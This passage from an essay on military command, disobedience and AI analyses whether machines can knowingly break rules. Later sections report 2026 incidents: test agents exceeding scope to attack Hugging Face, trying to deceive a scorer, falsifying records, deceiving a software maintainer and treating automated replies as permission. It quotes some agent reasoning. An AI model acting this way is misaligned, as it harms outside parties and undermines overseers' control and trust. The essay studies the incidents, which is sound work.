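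Having the machine look for bad motives is harder to defend. Grimal and Pollard want it to reject any order influenced by human error, even a lawful one. Suppose a captain hates the enemy because they killed his brother, and he orders a sensible attack on their artillery. If the machine refuses because of his hatred, the artillery keeps firing at his men.

### Disobedience, or obedience to an earlier order

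Suppose a general tells a captain never to attack hospitals, and a colonel later orders him to attack one. If the captain refuses, he is still obeying the general. Arkin's governor seems to be in a similar position when it blocks an operator's attack, because it is following a higher-priority instruction from the people who wrote its constraints.

The captain and the governor differ if the general's order is the criminal one. If machines with ethical governors had been guarding the villages in 1956, headquarters could have removed the prohibition on shooting unarmed civilians and added an obligation to shoot anyone outdoors after 5 p.m. The governors would then have permitted the killings, because they would have had no other standard. The officers who held their fire had also received their instructions from above, but they could see that the instructions were wrong.

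A machine programmed to refuse unlawful orders is therefore still obeying whoever last had the power to change its program. Its refusals are useful, but they mainly protect people from errors and crimes by those lower down the hierarchy.

General AI models are a less clear case. Holland Michel's *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), an essay for the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, uses "agentic refusal" for cases where a system, to stay aligned with a higher goal, rejects or departs from an instruction. His examples include chatbots that will not explain how to make mustard gas. Developers train these models to refuse, but the models can also refuse requests that nobody anticipated, and a user with a clever argument can sometimes persuade them to comply. Both facts suggest that something like reasons affects what they do. Their training does not show that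 the refusal is mere obedience, since soldiers also learn from their instructors which orders to refuse.

A machine that refuses an unlawful order satisfies the rule-breaking condition only if it could have understood the rule and carried out the order anyway, as Dahan did.

Holland Michel raises a different worry, about the person whose order the machine refuses. He argues that preventing people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it. If a machine will not let an officer attack civilians, he thinks the officer can no longer follow the law deliberately. He describes the result as "some third thing", neither compliance nor non-compliance.

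This seems wrong about an officer who chooses lawful targets himself. Like Jones in Frankfurt's example, he acts for his own reasons, and it doesn't matter that a device would have stopped him if he had decided otherwise. It also seems wrong about an officer who orders an attack on a village and is angry when the machine refuses. He hasn't complied with anything, and under the Rome Statute he may be guilty of an attempt. Holland Michel is more convincing about a third officer, who approves every target without looking because he assumes the machine will catch any mistakes. This officer has stopped applying the law, and if the machine misses something, nobody else will have checked.

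### Wrongful refusals and deception

A machine that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders to attack, of which 10 are unlawful. The machine refuses 9 of those 10, but it also refuses 1% of the lawful orders, or about 100. Only 9 of its roughly 109 refusals are then correct. Commanders would soon expect any refusal to be a mistake, and would be tempted to override the correct ones too.

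Some of the 100 wrongful refusals would lead to deaths, for example if a patrol under fire called for support and did not get it. Grimal and Pollard compare their test to the anti-stall systems in aircraft, which correct a pilot's errors automatically. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in one such system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. The pilots of those planes knew how to fly them, but the software kept pushing the nose down. Grimal and Pollard reply that their machine could only block force, never authorise it, which limits the damage it can do. This is a good reply to the worry about accidental attacks, but the patrol would still go without support.

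They also ask whether a robot that wrongly disobeys should face consequences for insubordination. They say the simple answer is to reprogram it. They consider some form of discipline as a milder option but admit that losing leave or pay would hardly motivate a robot.

An enemy could also cause wrongful refusals on purpose. If fighters learn that a machine never fires near cemeteries, they can hold their meetings there. They might paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, or feed false images to the machine's sensors. Such tricks also fool human soldiers, and the law already forbids some of them. But a trick that works on one machine will probably work on every copy of it, whereas one soldier among many may notice that the truck is riding too low for an ambulance. The first stage of Grimal and Pollard's test protects against forged orders, but not against forged evidence that a genuine order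 is unlawful. A preventative refusal would be especially useful to an enemy, because one successful deception could block a series of attacks.

Letting humans override the machine, as Arkin's two operators can, would correct mistaken refusals, but it would also let two determined criminals override a correct one. The reports to lawyers and outside authorities that Arkin proposes could deter them, though less so if the lawyers answer to them.

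### Obedient machines and abuse of power

A ruler who wants to do something terrible usually needs many people to help him. Some may refuse, warn the victims or work slowly, and he cannot be sure which of them will. If machines that always obey replaced these people, he would need only the few who control the machines.

This is one of the main concerns of "Law-Following AI" (2025), by the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They call AI agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to the people they work for but ignore the law. A human henchman may have a conscience and has reason to fear prison. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, particularly in government, should be designed to refuse illegal actions even when their superiors demand them. Unlike Arkin, they do not expect programmers to translate a few laws into code, because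 current models can read and interpret laws in ordinary language. They also propose that legislatures impose legal duties directly on AI agents.

People can easily exaggerate how reliably humans refuse unlawful orders. Dahan's platoon obeyed, and soldiers have carried out most of history's massacres. Soldiers who want to refuse may fear a court martial or looking like cowards to their friends. Grimal and Pollard point out that a machine has no career or family to worry about. A machine really committed to the law might have done better at Kafr Qasim than most soldiers would.

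But soldiers have the advantage of differing from one another. The curfew order went to several units, and most of the officers who received it did not carry it out. If copies of one machine had guarded all the villages, they would probably have either all refused or all fired. Someone who gained control of their software could have decided for all of them at once whether to fire.

A machine that follows the law also needs an interpretation of the law. The order at Kafr Qasim is an easy case, since shooting labourers and children on their way home is plainly murder. But rulers who abuse their power often have lawyers who can write an opinion calling it legal, as the American government's lawyers did for harsh interrogations. If the machine has to accept the government's interpretation, it will refuse only what the government admits is illegal. If it relies on its own, the government depends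 on software, and on the company that trained it, to determine what the law is.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American government and the AI company Anthropic argued publicly about almost exactly this problem. The US military already used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in classified systems for intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. The Pentagon wanted the terms to allow "any lawful use".

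Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) that autonomous weapons could lead to abuses of power, because a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The following month, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that constitutional protections in the military depend on humans who would, one hopes, disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons might remove those protections.

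At the height of the dispute, however, Amodei's main argument was about reliability. In a public statement on 26 February, he said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He also said that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment that professional soldiers do. If the models improved enough, the reliability argument would no longer apply, but the argument about illegal orders would remain and might become stronger, because a more reliable machine would be less likely to fail when carrying out an illegal order.

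There are also good arguments for the Pentagon's position. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, report its argument that military operations involve grey areas where categorical restrictions are impracticable, and that existing law already governs what the armed forces do. Officials said a private company should not overrule a decision to go ahead with a lawful use. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. On this view, the dispute was about who decides. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also has reason to worry about relying on a supplier that might object, in the middle of a war, to how he uses its product.

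Dorsey and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because "any lawful use" leaves the government to interpret the law that is supposed to limit it. They also find Anthropic's restrictions quite minimal. The company did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, or software that recommends targets to a human who then approves them.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the government designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had typically kept for foreign adversaries. The designation could make it hard for defence contractors to use Claude. The Pentagon quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force.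 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also says that a Pentagon memo from January apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons. If so, a promise to follow existing policy gives less protection than it used to.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier and did not settle whether a machine should be able to fire without a human.

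Anthropic's employees refused to sell Claude for certain purposes, but Claude itself did not refuse an order. The Pentagon could go to another company. A supplier's refusal is useful mostly for delaying the buyer or warning the public. Suppliers also refuse in advance, and they will not be there when someone gives the order. Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have kept a human involved in each attack, and that person might refuse to fire if he could see enough to know that the order was wrong.

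## Mission command: subordinates trusted to depart from orders

On 2 April 1801 a British fleet under Admiral Sir Hyde Parker attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson led the main attack while Parker watched from his flagship to the north. Gun smoke hid much of the battle from Parker, but he could see distress signals from British ships that had run aground. At about 1.15 p.m. he signalled to break off the action. Nelson fought on, and his ships destroyed many Danish ships before the two sides agreed a truce.

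In the popular story, Nelson held a telescope to his blind eye so that he could not see the signal. History Today's *Nelson's Victory at Copenhagen* also gives the account of Colonel William Stewart, who was with him. When Stewart asked what the signal meant, Nelson angrily replied that it meant to leave off action, and added, "Now damn me if I do!" Sources also disagree about whether he disobeyed. The Royal Collection Trust describes the signal as an order to withdraw, but according to Fandom's wiki article *Battle of Copenhagen*, Parker had given Nelson permission to withdraw at his discretion.

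A wiki is a weak source on naval signals, but it matters whether Parker permitted Nelson to withdraw or ordered him to. If Parker only gave permission, Nelson used his discretion within an order, as Orwell did when he chose not to shoot. If Parker gave an order, Nelson departed from it, presumably because he thought that fighting on would better achieve what Parker had sent him to do. Nelson was not refusing an unlawful order in either case, since Parker could lawfully have told him to withdraw.

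### Orders that leave the method open

Many armies now want officers to do what Nelson did, within limits. ADP 6-0, the July 2019 doctrine publication that sets out the U.S. Army's version of mission command, traces the idea to the German *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave the details to subordinates. The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888.

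War on the Rocks' *When Not to Obey Orders* tells of a Prussian major who, during the war of 1866, answered a reprimand by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles reportedly replied that the king had made him a major trusting him to know when not to obey.

Under the American doctrine, a commander writes a short statement, called the commander's intent, of the operation's purpose and how things should stand when it ends. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The commander then orders subordinates to achieve a result and explains why, but doesn't tell them how. In 1864, for example, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as he could into enemy country, and left the plan to him. Sherman replied with a plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, so he evidently understood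 how his task fitted into Grant's campaign.

Sherman was using discretion that his orders gave him. The U.S. Army also expects what it calls disciplined initiative, which can mean setting an order aside. Subordinates should follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation. If there is time, they should tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to disappear, they "must depart from their orders". They must consider whether this will serve the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

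The Modern War Institute at West Point warns that a subordinate's disobedience can "disastrously bewilder his commander", because other units rely on the same plan. If Parker had sent ships to cover Nelson's withdrawal, they might have sailed into danger to protect a retreat that was not happening.

### Disciplined disobedience

General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, called for "disciplined disobedience" in a talk in May 2017. He expected future wars in which junior officers would often be unable to contact headquarters. In *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says*, Lopez (2017) reports Milley's example of an officer ordered to seize Hill 101 as part of a plan to destroy the enemy. The officer finds the enemy on Hill 102 instead. Milley thought the officer should take Hill 102 without having to call back for permission.

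Milley said disobedience must not be "willy-nilly" and must serve the purpose of the order, which the commander must have explained. Barno and Bensahel (2017), in *Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know*, quote his further condition that "you must be morally and ethically correct". They also note that one of his predecessors had endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s. Milley complained that the Army taught mission command but micromanaged its people every day, and he did not think they would suddenly learn to act independently once a war began.

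"Disobedience" is a slightly misleading word for taking Hill 102, because the officer is doing what his commander would probably have ordered if the commander had seen where the enemy was. This matters for command responsibility because the *Bemba* judges treated disregard for orders as a sign that a commander lacked control. Unlike an officer who goes off to loot a village, the officer on Hill 102 is still under control, because he is pursuing his commander's purpose in a way the commander approved in advance, and he would presumably come back if told to.

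### What the commander still owes

A commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. According to the U.S. Army, he remains "solely responsible and accountable" for what his subordinates do. This means that a commander whose operation fails cannot excuse himself by saying he left it to a captain. It can't be meant as a statement of criminal law, since a soldier who murders a prisoner is guilty himself.

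He must therefore state his intent clearly, provide enough troops and supplies, and train the captain to make such decisions. He must check on the captain during the operation and give directions when necessary. In training, he should let subordinates find their own solutions, and stand by them when they make mistakes in good faith.

It is less clear what a commander owes his subordinates after a mistake in combat. In 2017 Breaking Defense quoted an Army War College scholar who asked whether the Army would stand by an officer whose initiative had led to heavy casualties or a friendly-fire incident. The scholar answered, "we're still grappling with that".

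A machine could take part in some of this. Suppose an AI agent controls a group of drones, and a captain tells it to watch Hill 101 because he wants to find the enemy's guns. If the guns turn up on Hill 102, an agent that can interpret the captain's reason may send a drone there without asking. The captain could test the agent in exercises beforehand, watch what it does, and take over. If it makes a mistake, he may be able to correct it by explaining what he wanted, but sometimes an engineer will have to change the software.

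Standing by the agent after a mistake makes little sense, however. A lieutenant may stick to a useless order because he fears for his career, so his commander has to reassure him that he can take risks. The agent has no career to fear for, but the captain needs reassurance because he will have to explain why he relied on it.

### Commanding AI agents

Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, thinks the armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) draws on his experience running dozens of agents on computers in his basement. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do, and they keep working when he is out of reach.

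Nichols wants commanders to learn what each agent can do, task by task, as they would with a soldier's qualifications. An agent's abilities can be very uneven. In tests by the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task. Once a commander knows an agent's abilities, he can give it an intent that suits them and see how well it performs when out of contact. Nichols proposes trial units in which ten humans, including a lawyer, command agents on real missions. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force.

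Nichols comes close to arguing that a subordinate must be able to break rules. In June 2026 an American national security memorandum ordered a revision of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so that such systems would "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that respect requires discretion, which he defines as "the choice to follow a rule or break it". He knows of no tool that can break rules, but thinks subordinates can, whether "human or agentic".

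This definition combines discretion with the ability to violate a rule. Nichols gives good reasons to think his agents can act on a purpose, but hardly any evidence that they can knowingly violate a rule. He also accepts that an agent has no guilty mind in law, and that the commander must answer for whatever it does. So his agents are subordinates in that someone gives them tasks, assesses them and supervises them, but not in the sense of Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which requires subordinates to be able to commit crimes.

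A test pilot makes a more modest proposal in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, based on flying with autonomous aircraft. When an ordinary aircraft does something unexpected, the crew assumes a malfunction. An autonomous one may have found a better way to do its job, so the pilot wants manuals that teach operators to judge each surprise on its merits. The same manoeuvre might save a fighter pilot by distracting an opponent, or it might cause a collision. Operators would also need estimates of how likely the autonomous system is to fail at a given task, because tasks that are easy for a human may be hard for the system.

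Parker had a similar problem at Copenhagen, where he had to work out through the smoke whether Nelson was winning or being reckless. But the pilot compares the new job to handling a dog. A handler can learn when to trust a dog that pulls in an unexpected direction, but that doesn't make the dog a subordinate in law.

### Initiative and interpretation

Philosopher Jovana Davidovic regards the abilities that Nichols values as the main problem. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), she objects to using agents built on large language models, which can interpret ordinary language, to combine battlefield data or manage a battle in lethal operations, though not to every military use. She identifies four features that make them attractive for these tasks.

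- They take the initiative. An agent can decide to send another drone for a closer look, and it decides when to consult a human.
- They interpret. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent works out what the difference means.
- They pursue goals. Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent sets its own sub-goals for surveillance and interception, and changes their order when a new aircraft appears.
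- They remember. An agent may treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

Davidovic argues that these features transfer important judgments from humans to the agent. When the agent turns an order into sub-goals, it reinterprets what the commander wanted. When it treats two apparently identical situations differently because of its memory, an officer may be unable to tell whether it had information he lacked or made a mistake. As a minimum standard for human control, she proposes that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. If the agent's choices explain why the army hit one lorry and not another, the army hasn't met the standard.

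Davidovic answers the objection that a human still approves each strike by comparing that human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man in good faith because a police officer left out the video that supported his alibi. The officer's choice explains the charge much better than the prosecutor's does. She also thinks neither testing nor live supervision would be enough, because testing happens too long before the attack to explain it, and agents process so much data so fast that only another AI system could supervise them in real time.

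However, a good human subordinate has all four features. Nelson took the initiative, interpreted what he saw and remembered earlier battles, and Parker could not follow what he was doing. Mission command deliberately moves initiative and interpretation from the commander to subordinates. A human intelligence officer also chooses what the general sees.

Davidovic could answer that in these cases the judgment moves from one human to another. Nelson's decision explains the victory at Copenhagen, even though Parker had decided otherwise. If an agent had led the attack, no human's judgment would explain why it went on. This seems right, so mission command can't show that handing the same decisions to a machine is harmless. But the argument relies on how such agents work, no trials support it, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have gone in using them this way. According to War on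 the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, which turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leaves the choice of targets to people. Those people could easily end up in the prosecutor's position.

There is a little evidence about how staff behave in that position. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College in which a team asked an AI system based on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan ignored resource limits. The players noticed after half an hour, but one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that mission command cannot be automated, because it depends on human judgment in unprecedented situations. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal, and the model was already old. In another exercise they fault the AI for not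 bringing up Taiwan, but the students hadn't mentioned it either.

### Two kinds of trust

A soldier trusts his rifle to fire when he pulls the trigger and his sergeant not to abandon him. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that autonomous weapons fall awkwardly between these two kinds of trust. In their slides on the subject, they call the first kind thin trust, which requires only that something behaves predictably in familiar conditions. The second kind, thick trust, requires understanding someone's values and beliefs well enough to know why he acts, so that you can rely on him in conditions nobody has trained for.

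Mission command requires thick trust. Milley couldn't predict which hill his officer would take, because that depended on where the enemy was, but he could trust the officer to understand the purpose and care about it. An autonomous weapon that adapts to new situations is too unpredictable for thin trust, and soldiers don't know its reasons well enough for thick trust. Roff and Danks therefore expect that more autonomy will make soldiers trust such weapons less, at least in the near future. They suggest giving each weapon a specialised handler, training it with its unit, and changing how armies develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them.

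Current AI agents can give reasons in plain language, but those reasons can be a poor guide to what the agent does next, as with the model that wrote that it should not read a colleague's file and then read it. People are unreliable in this way too, but soldiers usually live and train together for months, so they have time to learn whose word they can trust.

Thick trust probably does not require the ability to break rules. Someone might argue that it does, because you can only trust a person who could betray you. But a general would have no reason to trust a captain less for caring so much about the law of war that he was unable to shoot a prisoner.

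### Setting an order aside without breaking a rule

This captain would also be very good at mission command. He would take Hill 102 when the enemy was there, and he would never kill prisoners to get there faster. So a subordinate can practice mission command without being able to violate rules. He must be able to understand a purpose and set an instruction aside for it, but that need not be a violation, since the doctrine tells officers to depart from orders that no longer serve their purpose.

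For the same reason, an agent that does well under mission command has not yet met the rule-breaking condition. If it sends its drone to Hill 102, it has shown that it can represent an instruction, see its purpose and act against its wording, but not that it can knowingly break a rule it was not free to set aside.

But in practice the two abilities may be hard to separate. Suppose an ordinary captain is holding thirty prisoners and can't reach Hill 102 in time if he leaves men behind to guard them. If he thinks only about the purpose of his orders, the rule against killing prisoners will look like another instruction that no longer fits the situation. He has to understand that his general's purpose cannot override this rule. An AI agent that was good at pursuing purposes but did not understand this would be more dangerous than one that went to Hill 101 and stayed there.

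## AI agents that broke their instructions in 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Like the captain who can't reach Hill 102 in time unless he gets rid of his prisoners, they had a goal and a rule that stood in the way. Some wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do, and then carried on.

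The chess experiments and the tests that followed did not settle whether any AI model can knowingly break a rule, since the clearest case was one model opening one file. Much more evidence comes from the summer of 2026, although some of it is hard to interpret.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent received a target program and one specified flaw, and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart from one another and off the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

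Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and stated that success by any other means would count as failure.

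Some of the tasks were impossible on those terms. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data, including four private code repositories.

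Wijk and colleagues, who saw the agents' reasoning, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags without using the specified flaw. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. This contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents did not know they were hacking and may not have thought of their search for answers as cheating. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. OpenAI's own report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had.

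The agents also took orders from one another. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others asked the rest to hold off while they finished a job. Another agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing. It delayed, and a second agent urged it to keep its word. It apparently decided to go ahead, partly for reasons of fairness.

### What the agents wrote about the limits

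The models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that attacking those systems was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

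A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to join. Another had enough access to shut down or delete Hugging Face's servers but left them alone for ethical reasons, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but first asked the other agents whether they objected. One objected that this would be manipulating a person outside the test, and the third agent dropped the idea.

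These were exceptions, as more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack joined in. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. One thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to report anything.

This evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many very long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also could not rule out that it had misled them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. Their finding that agents knew they were doing something unintended came from a search of only 10 to 30 records. About 7% of the records also contained entries the agents had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

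### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behaviour later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not allow, aimed at real people and organisations.

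Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so these rates may be weak evidence of how either model usually behaves.

Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited what it had done earlier to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

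It is less clear that Mythos 5 knowingly broke a rule. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and ruled out several systems, but didn't tell the agents how they could use the internet. Nobody had told them not to deceive people either. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI is also unsure when the agent realized it was dealing with real people. The editing suggests it knew someone would object, but an agent that thought it was playing a hacking game would also have reason to hide its moves from the game's characters.

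AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the September results. The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, did so in 29.2%. AISI then reworded the prompt to restrict the agents to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes carried out attacks on other simulated targets. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain all of the attacks, though AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

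Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under mission command, a commander who tells a captain to use his judgement trusts him to know what the commander would never approve. Astra seems to have treated the same words as a way around the limit.

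OpenAI reported better results for the same model. In its tests of web browsing and ordinary computer work, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. Both findings may be correct, since an agent may respect limits in office work but not in a hacking exercise.

### Knowing violation or a trained habit

The chess cases raised four questions about whether an agent can violate a rule. Judged by those questions, the case that the Hugging Face agents can do so is stronger than for any other machine considered so far.

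The agents could state the rule in their own words, and at least one applied it to an outside company that the agent had no authority to attack.

It is harder to say whether the rule could guide the agents. They worked hard to look as if they had followed it, but that only requires predicting what a scorer will punish. The few agents that gave something up are better evidence. The one that objected to the email tried as hard as the others to get Hugging Face's data, but still ruled out one way of getting it. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that instructions can make a large difference, but because OpenAI changed the software at the same time, they may not explain the whole drop.

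Many of the agents appear to have broken the rule knowingly, not because they misread the facts.

No human spoke to the agents during the attack, so nobody tested whether a human could have corrected them by giving reasons. They did accept correction from one another. The agent that wanted to send the email may have responded to the reason it was given, or just to the word "veto", which the agents had adopted as a signal to stop.

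The other explanation is that training had taught the agents to do whatever produced a passing score. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and found that it had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent gave itself more control over its computer than it was supposed to have, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. On this view, the agents did what their training had rewarded, like the Soviet dogs that looked for diesel tanks.

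The task was also badly designed. Only 22% of the ExploitGym tasks were ones no model had solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and OpenAI's technical report treats the episode as a rare combination of circumstances. But an impossible task is different from an unclear one, and the agents could have reported that they had failed, just as a student can write that an exam question has no answer and lose the marks.

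The two explanations are compatible. A soldier whose unit has always praised him for looting will probably loot more, but he still understands the rule he is breaking. Similarly, an agent's training can explain why it tried so hard to pass, but that doesn't show that it failed to understand the rule. The dogs are different because they didn't know they were supposed to attack German tanks.

More seriously, the agents' written reasoning may have had little to do with what they did. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in the chain of thought. The Decoder reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If a model can cheat without writing about it, something other than its written reasoning must cause at least some of the cheating. The same thing may cause the cheating when a model does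 write about the rule, so an agent that wrote "We should continue" might have continued even if it had written something else.

People often misreport their motives too, but courts still convict them, partly because their behavior in other situations helps show what they understood. Researchers could get similar evidence about these agents by changing one reason at a time and comparing what the agents do. For example, they could tell half of them that Hugging Face had agreed to the attack. Until somebody does this, it seems likely but not certain that some current agents can knowingly break a rule. We can therefore no longer assume that agents like these lack this ability, though we can still safely assume it of missiles.

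### The same problem in wartime

Kwik and Wiese (2025) suggest that AI agents defending computer networks in a war might learn to misuse protected emblems. The ICRC has proposed a digital version of one such emblem, the red cross, to mark medical services' computer systems. Under the Rome Statute, improper use of the emblem is a war crime if it results in death or serious injury.

Suppose an army rewards an agent for keeping its servers running. During training the agent tries many ways of labelling them, and the attacks on a server stop when it is marked as belonging to a hospital. If the agent has learned only that this label stops attacks, it does not understand what the protective emblem means. Its behaviour still does not conform to the rule against misusing the emblem, and the people who trained it made a serious mistake.

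Now suppose the agent's instructions forbid it to use the emblem. The servers are about to fail, and the agent writes that the emblem is only for medical systems but that it will use it anyway because nothing else is working. This is close to what happened in July. It looks much more like a violation, but in both cases enemy commanders who discover the trick will be less willing to spare real hospitals.

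OpenAI regards the combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents as unusual, but it would be fairly common in a war. Armies often give soldiers tasks that they cannot complete lawfully with the resources they have, and expect them to fail rather than commit a crime. An agent that has learned never to give up is badly suited to such orders.

### Who answered for the incidents

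OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and locked away its copies. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike and gave METR and Redwood Research access to the records. It also paused a large training run, which it restarted on 28 August after introducing new safety requirements.

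OpenAI had already seen warning signs. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its own research system. It fixed the flaws it had found, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some could have led to an earlier response.

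AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its own alarm, informed the people affected and planned an outside review by METR. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had accessed three organisations' systems during tests, because a contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics.

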